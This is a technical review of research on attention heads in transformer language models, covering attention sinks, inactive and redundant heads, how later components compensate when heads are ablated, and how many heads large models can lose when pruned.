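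One model was trained with a start marker at the beginning of every text. Removing the marker reduced the share of heads with a sink from 91% to almost none and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The typical probability of the correct token fell from about 7% to 0.05%. The model had never processed a text without the marker, so the damage could come largely from the unfamiliar input rather than from excessive mixing. A model trained without a fixed marker used whatever token came first as its sink and reached a loss of 2.70, so the marker itself isn't necessary.

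Gu and colleagues gave each head another place to direct its attention by adding a learned key with a value fixed at zero. In the resulting model, 73% of heads had their sink on this extra key and none had it on the first token, while the loss was essentially unchanged (3.72 compared with 3.73). When the extra key had a large fixed value instead of zero, the sink returned to the first token. Heads evidently need a position that can absorb excess attention while adding almost nothing to the output.

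They also replaced softmax with a sigmoid function that scores each token separately, so the weights no longer have to sum to one. Sinks nearly disappeared, but they came back when the researchers rescaled the sigmoid weights to sum to one. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45% to 2%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. So the requirement that weights sum to one is a large part of what causes sinks, and a model of this size can do nearly as well without them. A head with sigmoid attention can still limit mixing by giving every token a small weight, so this result doesn't refute the argument about mixing.

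### Finding inactive heads by the size of their output

Attention to the first token is only an indirect sign that a head is inactive. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, compared it with other signs by zeroing the heads that each one picked out. They used 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and six basic scores:

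| What the score measures | Sign of an inactive head |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | High |
| Average entropy of the attention weights | Low |
| Length of the first token's value | Small |
| Average length of all values | Small |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | Small |
| Average length of the head's output | Small |

Each score also has a version divided by the average for the head's layer, making 12 scores in total. The division accounts for large differences in typical size between layers. In Llama 3.2-3B, a value vector of length 1 may be among the longest in the first layer but among the shortest in the last.

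The choice of heads was not fixed. For every new question, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues scored all the heads on that input and zeroed those that passed the threshold, leaving the model's weights frozen. They repeated this with seven thresholds per score, set to remove up to about 30% of the heads, and measured accuracy on MMLU. The table shows the largest share of heads they could zero, averaged over the questions, while accuracy stayed within 1% of its original level:

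| Model | First-token score | Best of the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.01% | 10.97% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 1.46% | 19.54% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 models | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The comparison somewhat favors the new scores. The last column reports the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen on the same test, while the first-token score is a single measure. The averages also include four versions of OLMo-2-7B, where the first-token score does especially badly. Without them, the averages are 5.9% and 10.3%. But one new score, the average length of the output relative to the layer, was the best of all 12 in eight models, so having more scores to choose from doesn't fully explain the advantage.

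Output length should work better than the first-token score because that score uses only some of the attention weights and ignores the values they multiply. Suppose one head gives the first token a weight of 0.95, but the other tokens have values of length 10. Its output could have a length of about 0.5. A second head gives the first token only 0.1 and spreads the rest over tokens whose values all have length 0.02, so its output can hardly exceed 0.02. The first-token score would wrongly remove the first head and keep the second. It also misses heads whose sink is a full stop or other punctuation mark.

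The two kinds of score pick out mostly different heads. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score to select about 10% of the heads in Llama 3.1-8B. For every other score except the layer-adjusted version of the first-token score, fewer than 19% of the selected heads were also selected by the first-token score. Random selection would give an overlap of about 10%.

Output length also varies less than the first-token score from one kind of text to another. Selecting 15% of the heads in OLMo-2-7B-Instruct required a first-token score threshold of 0.077 on MMLU but 0.265 on PIQA, a test of physical common sense. A head at the MMLU threshold gives the first token only about 8% of its attention, which is hardly a sink. The heads selected by this score were mostly in late layers on MMLU, but many were in early layers on PIQA. The thresholds for relative output length were 0.457 on MMLU and 0.435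 on PIQA, and the selected heads were in much the same layers on both tests.

A head with a short output vector can still matter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measure the vector before the output matrix, which can lengthen it, and later layers may be sensitive to the direction of even a small vector. Multiple-choice accuracy depends only on the answer at the last token, so it could miss damage to longer generated text. The 12% figure is therefore best read as how much of the model's attention is idle on a typical exam question, not how many heads could be permanently deleted.

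Fine-tuning has little effect on inactive heads. The fine-tuned models had almost the same distribution of scores as their base models, and Gu and colleagues found about as many attention sinks in most chat models as in the base versions. Heads therefore seem to become inactive during pretraining.

### How sinks grow during training

Gu and colleagues trained a model with about 60 million parameters for 20,000 steps. Attention sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and then became more common. They didn't appear when the researchers trained on much less data for the same number of steps. A lower learning rate delayed and weakened them. Moderate weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero during training, made them more common.

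Guo and colleagues explain the growth as a feedback loop. When the model can already predict the next token without the head, the values of ordinary tokens would only disturb that prediction. Moving attention to the start marker then lowers the loss, provided that the marker's own value is small. Once a head gives the marker most of its attention, any content in the marker's value disturbs many predictions, so training shrinks that value. Attending to the marker then disturbs predictions even less, so training moves more attention to it.

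In a simplified version of their toy model, they proved that the marker's score grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of training time:

$$\text{score}(t) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\log t$$

Training for ten times as long raises the score by about 1.15, which multiplies the marker's weight relative to any other token by about 3.2. The score never stops growing, but its growth affects the predictions less and less. When Guo and colleagues replaced softmax with a function that can give every token zero weight, the toy model learned the task equally well and neither half of the loop started.

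The same sequence appears in OLMo-7B, whose developers released copies saved during training. In the one layer that Guo and colleagues describe in detail, the first token and the full stop quickly came to receive more than 90% of the attention, and their values shrank between steps 10,000 and 100,000. They measured this on a single pair of short sentences, so it is little more than a consistency check. Still, the explanation fits the results of the sigmoid experiments. It also accounts for heads like the one for code, because training would make a head inactive only on inputs where its output doesn't help.

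### A theory of how heads divide the work

This explains how a head becomes inactive, but not why a model ends up with more heads than it needs. Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, analyse a model simple enough to follow mathematically. Each text is a list of vectors $x_1, \dots, x_L$ that consist of random noise, except that one of them also contains a signal. The model has to output that vector. The signal is a mixture of a few hidden features, which are the same in every text, but the proportions vary. Each head $h$ has a single learned vector $k_h$, which it compares with every token, and the model averages the results from all $H$ heads:

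$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \frac{\exp(k_h \cdot x_\ell)}{\sum_{m}\exp(k_h \cdot x_m)}\; x_\ell$$

Early in training, all the heads move together towards the average signal and remain nearly interchangeable. They separate later, first along the feature that varies most between texts and then along subtler ones. The time before they separate grows with the logarithm of the vectors' length. If the average signal is zero, the heads learn almost nothing until they start to separate.

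In this model, a head that doesn't match the signal in a given text does harm, because softmax makes it spread its weight over the noise, which then enters the average. Sagitova and colleagues prove that if the signal can point in opposite directions, the error can't reach zero with ordinary softmax, however strong the signal is. Learning a fixed weight for each head doesn't solve the problem, because the head that should be off differs from text to text.

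They propose a changed softmax that normalizes all the heads together:

$$w_{h,\ell} = \frac{\exp(k_h \cdot x_\ell + b_h)}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_{h'}\sum_{m}\exp(k_{h'} \cdot x_m + b_{h'})}$$

where $b_h$ is a learned number for each head. Suppose there are two heads and three tokens, and $b_h$ is zero. The first head scores the tokens 4, 0 and 0, so it has found the signal in the first token. The second head scores them all 0. With ordinary softmax, the second head gives each token a third of its weight, and the average over both heads gives the first token only 65%. With joint normalization the first token gets 93%, because the second head's low scores count for little next to the first head's high one. The second head has become inactive for this text without any sink.

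Another variant adds a constant to the denominator of each head's softmax, so that the head's attention weights can sum to less than one. This has much the same effect as the extra key with a zero value that Gu and colleagues tested, and it also beats ordinary softmax here. Unlike joint normalization, it can't adjust a head's weights according to how confident the other heads are.

Joint normalization changes what the heads learn as well as how well they perform. With ordinary softmax, heads tend to learn combinations of features, such as the first plus the second or the first minus the second. With joint normalization, they tend to learn one feature each. Sagitova and colleagues saw the same difference when they used images of handwritten digits as the signal. Heads blended several digits under ordinary softmax and matched recognizable single digits under joint normalization.

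According to the theory, one head per possible signal is enough, with joint normalization, to give the best predictions that any method could make. If every text contains exactly one of the hidden features, that means one head per feature. If features can combine in many ways, the exact solution needs more heads, but an approximation can need far fewer. With four features in continuously varying proportions, five heads came close to the optimum.

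Any further heads are surplus in this model, and they do harm if they cannot switch off. That is a plausible reason for real models to develop sinks. But the theory covers a single layer with no residual stream and no learned value or output matrices, and real models could use any of these to filter out noise. Sagitova and colleagues point out that in another simplified setting, where a model learns linear regression from examples in its prompt, surplus heads are nearly harmless even if they cannot switch off.

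### When heads specialize in real models

Real models also specialize in stages. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked the heads that help Pythia models distinguish the meanings of ambiguous nouns, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured how well the distance between a model's two representations of "lamb" predicted people's ratings of how related the two meanings are. The predictions improved sharply at around steps 1,000 to 2,000 of 143,000, when induction heads also appear in these models. In Pythia-14M, the smallest version, they were almost as good by then as at the end of training, while larger models kept improving.

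Two heads in the third layer of Pythia-14M began attending from the noun to the clarifying word at about the same time. In "friendly sort of lamb", one attended to "of", so it was mostly tracking the previous token, while the other still attended to "friendly". Neither worked consistently when the clarifying word was a verb or another noun. Some heads in Pythia-410M did, and they also still attended to the clarifying word when other words separated it from the noun.

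Rivière and Trott then set the query and key weights of these heads to zero in copies of the models saved throughout training. The heads could no longer attend selectively, though they still passed on values. In the best layer of Pythia-14M, the model lost about 21 percentage points more of its original score than when they did the same to other heads in that layer. In the best layer of Pythia-410M, ablating six candidate heads did no more harm than ablating six others, except during a brief period early in training.

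They suggest that the larger model has several heads with overlapping functions. The comparison exaggerates the difference, since they disabled one or two of the small model's 24 heads (4–8%) but only six of the large model's 384 (under 2%). Still, those six heads tracked the clue most reliably, and the final layers could do without them. In the small model, one of the two heads mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, so the head responsible for a function can change as training continues.

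### Heads that come to resemble one another

Heads may also be redundant because they compute similar things. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) measures this by predicting one head's keys, queries or values from those of other heads. The prediction for a given token is the sum of the other heads' vectors, each multiplied by a fitted matrix. Its accuracy is measured by $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average.

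On ordinary web text, five other heads can predict a head's keys with an average $R^2$ of 0.76. A single other head often predicts them fairly well, but the paper gives the share of pairs with an $R^2$ above 0.5 as 75% in one place and about half in another. Before training, the average $R^2$ for pairs of heads in Llama 3.1-8B is below 0.05, so the similarity comes from training, not from the network's design.

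The paper traces it to the key matrices, using OLMo-2-7B training checkpoints. If two heads each read 128 independent directions of the residual stream, they could read up to 256 between them. If they read only 200, their overlap is 56. Within a layer, this overlap grew steadily during training for keys, more slowly for queries, and hardly at all for values.

Heads with similar keys can still produce different outputs if their queries or values differ. In Llama 3.1-8B, replacing half of the keys with predictions lowered the average score on six mathematics tests from 36.8% to 34.8%. Replacing half of the values lowered it to 32.5%, and replacing half of both lowered it to 30.0%. On five general benchmarks, replacing half of both lowered scores by 9.9 percentage points for Llama, 4.5 for Falcon3-10B and 5.5 for Qwen3-32B.

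These losses are too large for the replaced parts to count as redundant. The test is also milder than removing heads, because every head keeps its own queries and still runs. So heads overlap a good deal in how they label tokens, but much less in the information they pass on.

### Whether surplus heads help training

Many of the heads that a trained model can do without may still have helped it learn. Translation models trained from scratch with few heads score slightly lower than pruned models, but this is only weak evidence, because the pruned models started from fully trained weights.

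In *Multi-head or Single-head?*, Liu, Liu and Han (2021) rebuilt BERT-base's 12 layers of 12 heads as 144 layers with one head each, and shrank the feed-forward blocks to keep the number of parameters about the same. Each head in the deep version can use the output of all the heads before it, whereas heads in the same layer of BERT-base can't use one another's output.

The deep models did better:

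| Model | Several heads per layer | One head per layer |
|---|---|---|
| English–German translation (BLEU) | 27.9 | 28.4 |
| BERT-base, accuracy on MultiNLI | 84.4 | 85.6 |
| BERT-large, accuracy on MultiNLI | 86.3 | 87.7 |

But the deeper networks were much harder to train. With the standard starting weights, the translation model and the 384-layer version of BERT-large failed to learn properly, and the 144-layer version of BERT-base succeeded only with one particular choice of starting weights. All three trained well with a method that adjusts the starting weights to the depth of the network. The translation model's training computation also ran at about half the speed. Liu and colleagues conclude that putting many heads side by side helps mainly by keeping the network shallow enough to train reliably.

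This is a reason to have many heads per layer, and it fits the finding that a trained layer can often work with only one. It is only indirect evidence about surplus heads, because both designs have the same total number of heads and comparing them doesn't show what would happen with fewer. The designs also differ in both depth and the arrangement of their heads. A better test would train models of the same depth with different numbers of heads, repeat each training run many times, and record how often training fails as well as the final score.

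## How the rest of the model compensates for a removed head

Removing an inactive head barely affects performance because the head adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Removing a head that contributes to the model's computation can have just as little effect if the rest of the model compensates. An example with two identical heads shows how this compensation makes the usual methods of ranking heads misleading.

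### Two heads that do the same job

Suppose two heads each supply one unit of some signal, and the output can't rise above 1. With gates $g_1$ and $g_2$, the output is

$$y = \min(1,\; g_1 + g_2)$$

With both heads on, they supply 2 units and the output is 1. The output stays at 1 if only one head is turned off, and drops to 0 if both are.

Removing the heads one at a time therefore makes both look redundant. The gradient score is also zero for both, because lowering a gate from 1 to 0.9 leaves the output at 1. Averaging the gradient over the whole path from zero to full size, as Hao and colleagues do, works better because the output rises during the first half of that path, so each head scores 0.5.

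An additive regression like the one Bair and colleagues used can't describe this model. Fitted by least squares to all four combinations, it predicts an output of 1.25 with both heads on and subtracts 0.5 for each head removed, so all four predictions are off by 0.25. In a real search, the regression would probably show no sign that either head matters, because that requires a group containing both. With 100 random groups of about 20 heads out of 1,024, the chance that at least one group contains a particular pair is only about 4%.

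Neither head in this example changes its behaviour when the other one goes. The model simply had more of the signal than it needed.

The two heads in Pythia-14M that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous nouns may have overlapped like this for part of training. Rivière and Trott found that at training step 2,000, disabling both heads did much more damage than disabling either one. By the end of training, disabling one of them did nearly as much damage as disabling both. The early result is only suggestive, since disabling two heads with separate functions would also do more damage than disabling one. The heads are in the same layer, so neither could have responded to the other being disabled.

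### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Heads in later layers can compensate for a removed head. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found a clear case while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "After Mary and John reached the shop, John handed a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once.

A model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and softmax turns these scores into probabilities. GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The logits differ by 3.56 on average, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

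Three heads in the tenth and eleventh of the model's 12 layers perform most of the final step. These name mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it into the prediction. Two other late heads make whichever name they attend to less probable. Wang and colleagues speculate that these negative heads limit the model's loss when it is confidently wrong.

"Interpretability in the Wild" (Wang et al., 2022) used mean ablation to remove heads, replacing each head's output with its average over sentences of the same form that contained three unrelated names. This deleted the information about which name played which role but kept the information about grammar. Removing the name mover heads, which copy the correct name into the prediction, caused several other heads that had not been supplying the name to start copying it. The paper calls these backup name mover heads.

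Rushing and Nanda point out that the backup heads also copy names on more general text. These heads also started copying names when the researchers gave them the residual stream that the name movers normally read, before any head had copied the name. It seems more likely that the backup heads respond to a name that still needs copying than to another head's failure, and that an earlier head usually copies the name first.

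### When a whole attention layer is missing

Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout caused this compensation. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training, which can encourage a model to develop substitutes. But *The Hydra Effect* reports the same behaviour in Chinchilla 7B, a language model that Google DeepMind trained without dropout. Dropout therefore isn't necessary for compensation, though it may have contributed to it in GPT-2.

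The DeepMind researchers compared two measures of how much a layer matters. A layer's direct effect is what its own output adds to the logit of the model's top answer. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the researchers remove the layer and let the later layers recompute. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a named player is known for, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect. One would expect the opposite, because removing a layer also deprives later layers of their usual input.

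Researchers resample ablated one attention layer and measured every later layer's direct effect before and after. A later attention layer often contributed more to the answer after the ablation. When they removed layer 18 on one prompt, for example, layer 20 took over much of its role. Late feed-forward layers, which normally reduce the top answer's score, also reduced it less.

These changes were strongest at the middle layers, where together they restored about 70% of the lost logit. Attention layers contributed more of the recovery after early removals, and feed-forward layers contributed more after later ones.

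The model never loses a layer in ordinary use, so it's unclear why training would produce this compensation. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour models that still work without it.

### Measuring self-repair head by head

Rushing and Nanda measured the same kind of compensation for single heads and on ordinary text, using models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. They define it as

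$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Here $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's logit when head $h$ is resample ablated, and $\Delta\text{DE}_h$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. Ablation replaces its output with its output on an unrelated text, which adds about nothing, so its direct effect changes by about −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

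On average, over the 2% of tokens where each head's direct effect was largest, many heads in the later layers showed self-repair. The repair was incomplete, so ablating these heads still lowered the correct token's logit a little.

Compensation also varies widely around these averages. Later parts of the model might make up for almost none of the loss from removing a head on one token, but more than all of it on another, so that removing the same head improved the prediction. One head in Pythia-410M had a sizeable direct effect on many tokens, but the size of that effect did not predict how much the logit changed when the head was removed. Rushing and Nanda doubt that any simple rule or single mechanism explains all this.

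Incomplete repair is less of a problem for identifying which heads matter than for measuring how much they matter. A few heads matter far more than the rest, so they would usually stay near the top of a ranking by importance even after losing much of their measured effect. Heads near the cut-off are more likely to be misclassified.

The measure covers only what heads add directly to the prediction. Rushing and Nanda mention that models don't seem to compensate for removing previous-token heads and induction heads, but they describe this as anecdotal. It fits poorly with later experiments in which GPT-2 small could copy text almost as well without its main previous-token head.

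### Rescaling and feed-forward neurons

Some self-repair happens even in the last layer of Pythia-1B, where no later head or feed-forward block remains to respond. It comes from layer normalization, which divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size before the model computes the logits. If removing a head makes the stream smaller, the division makes everything left in it count for more. With $S$ as the divisor in the intact model and $S'$ as the divisor after the removal, the change in the logit is

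$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}_h$$

Suppose the correct logit is 10, the head's direct effect falls by 0.5, and the stream shrinks so that $S/S' = 1.02$. The first term is then +0.2 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. The 2% change in scale offsets more than a third of the head's direct effect, even though the outputs of the other heads and MLPs haven't changed.

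For one head in Pythia-160M, the residual stream shrank on 91% of the selected tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that, across many layers and models, rescaling makes up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. They had to cap each token's figure between 0 and 100% to get a usable average, and they treat the estimate as rough. Elsewhere they describe it as 30% of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. For example, if removing a head takes away a direct effect of 0.5, rescaling restores 0.15 and the other parts of the model together restore another 0.15, then rescaling makes up for 30% of the direct effect but accounts for half of the self-repair.

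Feed-forward neurons also contribute to self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron, responding to that head, subtracts 0.7, for a net contribution of 0.3. Without the head, the neuron subtracts nothing, so the logit falls by only 0.3 rather than 1. By the definition above, that counts as 0.7 of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

A few neurons often account for much of the compensation. For one late head in Llama-7B, a single neuron out of the 11,008 in the last feed-forward layer offset 10% of the head's direct effect in more than 40% of cases. But the neurons involved vary from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Many other neurons also changed slightly, but their effects largely cancelled out.

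### Opposition that exists before the removal

In anti-erasure, the neuron was already counteracting the head, and removing the head ends that opposition, so the model doesn't need to detect damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent self-repair is generally of this kind.

In one experiment, four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact asserted. In every model, one or two feed-forward neurons accounted for just over half of the model's preference for the right answer.

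Instead of deleting these neurons' signal, Ahmad and colleagues varied it. At a dose $\lambda$ of 1 the neuron has its normal value, at −1 it has the value it takes on the partner statement, and at 0 it sits halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later unit $r$, usually a single neuron, helped the right answer. The results lay close to a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

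The slope $\gamma_r$ measures how the unit's contribution changes with the signal, and $\text{own}_r$ is its contribution without the signal. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 0.2$ and $\gamma_r = -0.5$ contributes −0.3 in the intact model, 0.2 when the signal is removed and 0.7 when the signal is reversed. These values all lie on the same line, although the increase can look like a backup switching on. A true backup's contribution would stay flat until the signal became weak and then increase.

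Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope clearly different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the results at the half doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence of a gradual response, though another smooth curve might fit equally well.

The idea also gives a new reason to distrust zeroing. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 3, the midpoint, removes the signal, and setting it to 2 reverses the signal. Setting it to 0 puts it three times as far below the midpoint as reversal does, which is a dose of −3. Any unit with a negative slope therefore reacts more strongly to zeroing than to losing the signal alone.

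Ahmad and colleagues also tested ten heads from the naming task in GPT-2 small, the only ones their method could test. Seven followed the straight line, all with negative slopes. The researchers conclude that the backup heads were already working against the name movers in the intact model. That is plausible for those seven, but the other three did not follow the line. The evidence from newer models covers a single true-or-false task, and the researchers chose the later units because these units' outputs favour or suppress words about truth. A search among other units could find a different mix.

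Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the response in these experiments. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30%, because replacing a neuron's value with its value on a similar sentence doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream.

Many recent models seem to have neighbouring layers that oppose each other. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the average for adjacent layers was about −0.2, meaning that each layer partly undid the one before it in ordinary use, on nearly every token.

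They then scaled one layer's contribution up and down before it reached the next layer. Doubling the contribution made the next layer's output oppose it more strongly, roughly in proportion. Removing it made the similarity between the next layer's output and the missing contribution positive, so the next layer added some of what was missing. This happened most in the early layers.

In these models, the next layer cancels part of what a component writes, so removing the component has a smaller net effect. But Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers, so this may be weaker for a single head. They also found no such pattern in GPT-2, the model with the backup heads, so cancellation can't explain the compensation there.

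### Telling the explanations apart

Removing a head can therefore be harmless because the head was inactive, because another head was already doing the same work, or because later parts of the model changed in response. Those later parts can take over the head's job or stop opposing it.

Removing the head alone provides almost no evidence about which explanation is right. Three further measurements distinguish the explanations: the size of the head's output in the intact model, and the effects of two more ablations. The first ablation removes the head while holding the part suspected of compensating at its usual output, so that this part can't respond. The second removes both the head and the suspected part.

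| Why removing the head does little harm | Its output in the intact model | Head removed, suspected part held fixed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The head was inactive | Near zero | Little harm | No worse than removing the other part alone |
| Another head already did the same work | Substantial | Little harm | Serious harm |
| A later part takes over | Substantial | Serious harm | Serious harm |
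| A later part stops opposing the head | Substantial | Serious harm | About the same as removing the head alone |

The two identical heads from the start of this section fit the second row, because removing the first while holding the second at its usual output still leaves the output at 1. The neuron that subtracts 0.7 fits the last row, because if it keeps subtracting 0.7 after the head is removed, the net contribution drops from 0.3 to −0.7.

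To find which later components may be compensating for a removed head, one can measure each component's direct effect before and after the removal, as the DeepMind researchers did for layers. A simpler method is to compare the head's direct and total effects, which amounts to holding all later components fixed at once. But this also blocks the head's normal influence on those components. A previous-token head, which matters mainly because an induction head uses its output, would look unimportant.

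### Whether the other heads may adapt

All these responses happen within a single run, with the model's weights frozen. Further training allows much greater compensation because the remaining heads can learn new functions. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this difference explains a disagreement over whether important heads are the ones with recognizable roles.

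When Kovaleva and colleagues disabled single heads in BERT, the heads that mattered most tended not to have an interpretable attention pattern. By contrast, most of the heads that survived when Voita and colleagues pruned a translation model had a clear role. Wen and colleagues point out that the first experiment measures a head's importance with all other heads fixed, while the second lets the others adapt. With the other heads fixed, a head with a clear role looks unimportant if another part of the model can do the same job. Pruning leaves only a few heads to do all the necessary work, and clear roles such as attending to the previous word are apparently useful enough to keep.

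The definition that holds the other heads fixed is somewhat artificial, because models aren't trained to cope with losing a head. Under the definition that lets the other heads change, they may change so much that their roles are weak evidence about the original model. Voita and colleagues found that roles moved between heads when they pruned heavily.

Wen and colleagues offer this as a conjecture, and the two experiments also differ in model, task and method of removal. A direct test would prune one model both ways and compare the roles of the surviving heads.

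Their own experiments are a reason not to rely much on attention patterns in either case. They trained small transformers with one head in each of two layers to predict closing brackets in strings such as "[()]". The obvious method is to attend to the last bracket that is still open. All the models reached at least 97% accuracy, but most did not show that pattern, and models trained from different random starts had patterns that differed almost as much as randomly generated ones would. A model forced to attend equally to every token was more than 99% accurate. In another task, where the model only had to copy its input, one head showed a clear pattern of attending to closing brackets, although this had nothing to do with copying.

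### Importance and prunability

Which heads are removed may matter little if the remaining ones can adapt. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) removed heads at random, then trained the translation models for another 30 passes through the data and BERT for another 10. Their English-to-Russian model scored 29.09 BLEU with all 144 heads, 28.94 with 60% removed and 28.22 with 75% removed.

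BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI fell only from 83.69% to 83.02% after half its heads were removed at random and the model was retrained. The frozen model that Choi and colleagues tested lost about six points on the same task, even though they used the gradient score to choose which half to remove. Retraining therefore preserved far more accuracy than choosing the heads well.

Budhraja and colleagues then tested whether it helps to keep heads in the layers that Voita and colleagues had found most important, which are the lower layers for self-attention and the higher ones for encoder-decoder attention. For each amount of pruning, they trained one version that kept most of its heads in those layers and one that lost most of them there:

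| Heads removed | BLEU, important layers mostly kept | BLEU, important layers mostly pruned |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 29.62 | 29.43 |
| 40% | 29.17 | 29.57 |
| 50% | 29.01 | 29.35 |
| 60% | 28.99 | 28.78 |
| 75% | 28.48 | 28.35 |

Neither version was consistently better, and the differences were small. But this tests the importance of a head's layer rather than of the individual head. A stricter test would be to remove the individual heads that matter most to the trained model and then retrain.

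Location made some difference elsewhere. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all the heads from BERT's middle layers gave worse results than removing them from the same number of layers at the top and bottom. In translation, Budhraja and colleagues report no consistent preference among the three types of attention, but their figures suggest a slight advantage to removing heads from decoder self-attention. The version with the fewest heads there scored highest at three of the four levels of pruning. With 82% of heads removed, it scored 27.83, compared with 26.95 for the version with the fewest encoder-decoder heads.

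They also looked for heads that had compensated for the removed ones, by measuring how much each head's weights changed during BERT's retraining. The changes differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and they concluded that the remaining heads share the compensation about equally. That conclusion is shaky, because weights also change when a model learns a new task with all its heads in place, and a small change in one head can matter more than a large change in another. Removing the remaining heads one at a time after retraining would show more directly which ones the model had come to depend on.

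## How many heads large language models can lose, and what goes with them

A model can lose most of its attention heads, almost regardless of which ones are removed, if it is then retrained. Because retraining a model with billions of parameters is expensive, most studies of large language models keep the remaining weights frozen. Their estimates of how many heads can be removed range from about an eighth to more than two-thirds, partly because they measured different abilities. For example, a model can keep nearly all of its multiple-choice score while losing most of its ability to work through a mathematics problem.

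### OPT-66B

The first large-scale test used OPT-66B, a generative model that Meta released in 2022. It has 4,608 heads, 72 in each of its 64 layers, and attention accounts for 21.7 billion of its 66 billion parameters. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* ranked the heads by gradient score and zeroed them without retraining, as Michel and colleagues had done. It measured accuracy on 14 tasks, including science questions, common-sense reasoning and reading comprehension, with zero, one or five worked examples in the prompt.

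Removing up to about 70% of the heads, or roughly 15 billion parameters, changed average accuracy little. The model could lose only about 20% of its feed-forward layers when the prompt contained no examples, and about 10% when it did. Removing both 70% of the heads and 20% of the feed-forward layers lowered average accuracy on prompts without examples by five percentage points.

The researchers ranked the heads separately for each task and each number of examples, so the 70% figure doesn't describe a single smaller model. They also pruned heads for one task using another task's ranking. On the three tasks they tested this way, accuracy without examples held up until half the heads were gone, whichever ranking they used. Removing 70% of the heads using a ranking from the reading task ReCoRD sharply reduced accuracy on two common-sense tasks, COPA and Winogrande. A ranking averaged over all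 14 tasks worked almost as well as the task's own ranking on a new set of mathematics questions, but less well on LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the last word of a passage. For a general-purpose model, half is therefore a safer estimate than 70% of how many heads can be removed.

Even that figure may be too high for newer models. The researchers suggested that OPT-66B was undertrained, and later models were usually trained on far more text for their size. Many also share keys and values between heads, so each head may do more.

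### Removing heads that attend to the first token

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested whether attention to the first token shows which heads a newer model can lose. Using MMLU questions, they scored each head as Gu and colleagues did, by the average share of its attention that goes to the start marker. They then zeroed each head in turn and measured MMLU accuracy in Gemma-3-4B (272 heads), Llama 3.1-8B (1,024) and Qwen3-4B (1,152).

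Removing a high-scoring head hardly changed accuracy in any of the three models. Removing a low-scoring head had more varied effects and sometimes lowered accuracy, most clearly in Gemma, which has the fewest heads. Most high-scoring heads were in the later layers. Llama also had some in its early layers, where removing them occasionally lowered accuracy, so the score is less reliable there. A low score is also weak evidence that a head matters, since many low-scoring early heads in Gemma and Qwen were harmless to remove.

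Sok and colleagues then removed many heads permanently by zeroing their blocks of the output matrix, sparing the first and last layers and leaving all other weights unchanged. This is a much harder test than the one Sandoval-Segura and colleagues ran, because the same heads stay off for every text instead of being chosen afresh for every question.

The paper gives the amount of pruning as a ratio, such as 12.5%. This must be a share of heads, not of parameters, because a ratio of 12.5% in the main results raises Gemma-3-4B's perplexity only from 10.21 to 11.27. In an appendix, removing 12.5% of the model's parameters from attention alone eliminates attention from 23 of the 34 layers and raises perplexity to about 2.5 million.

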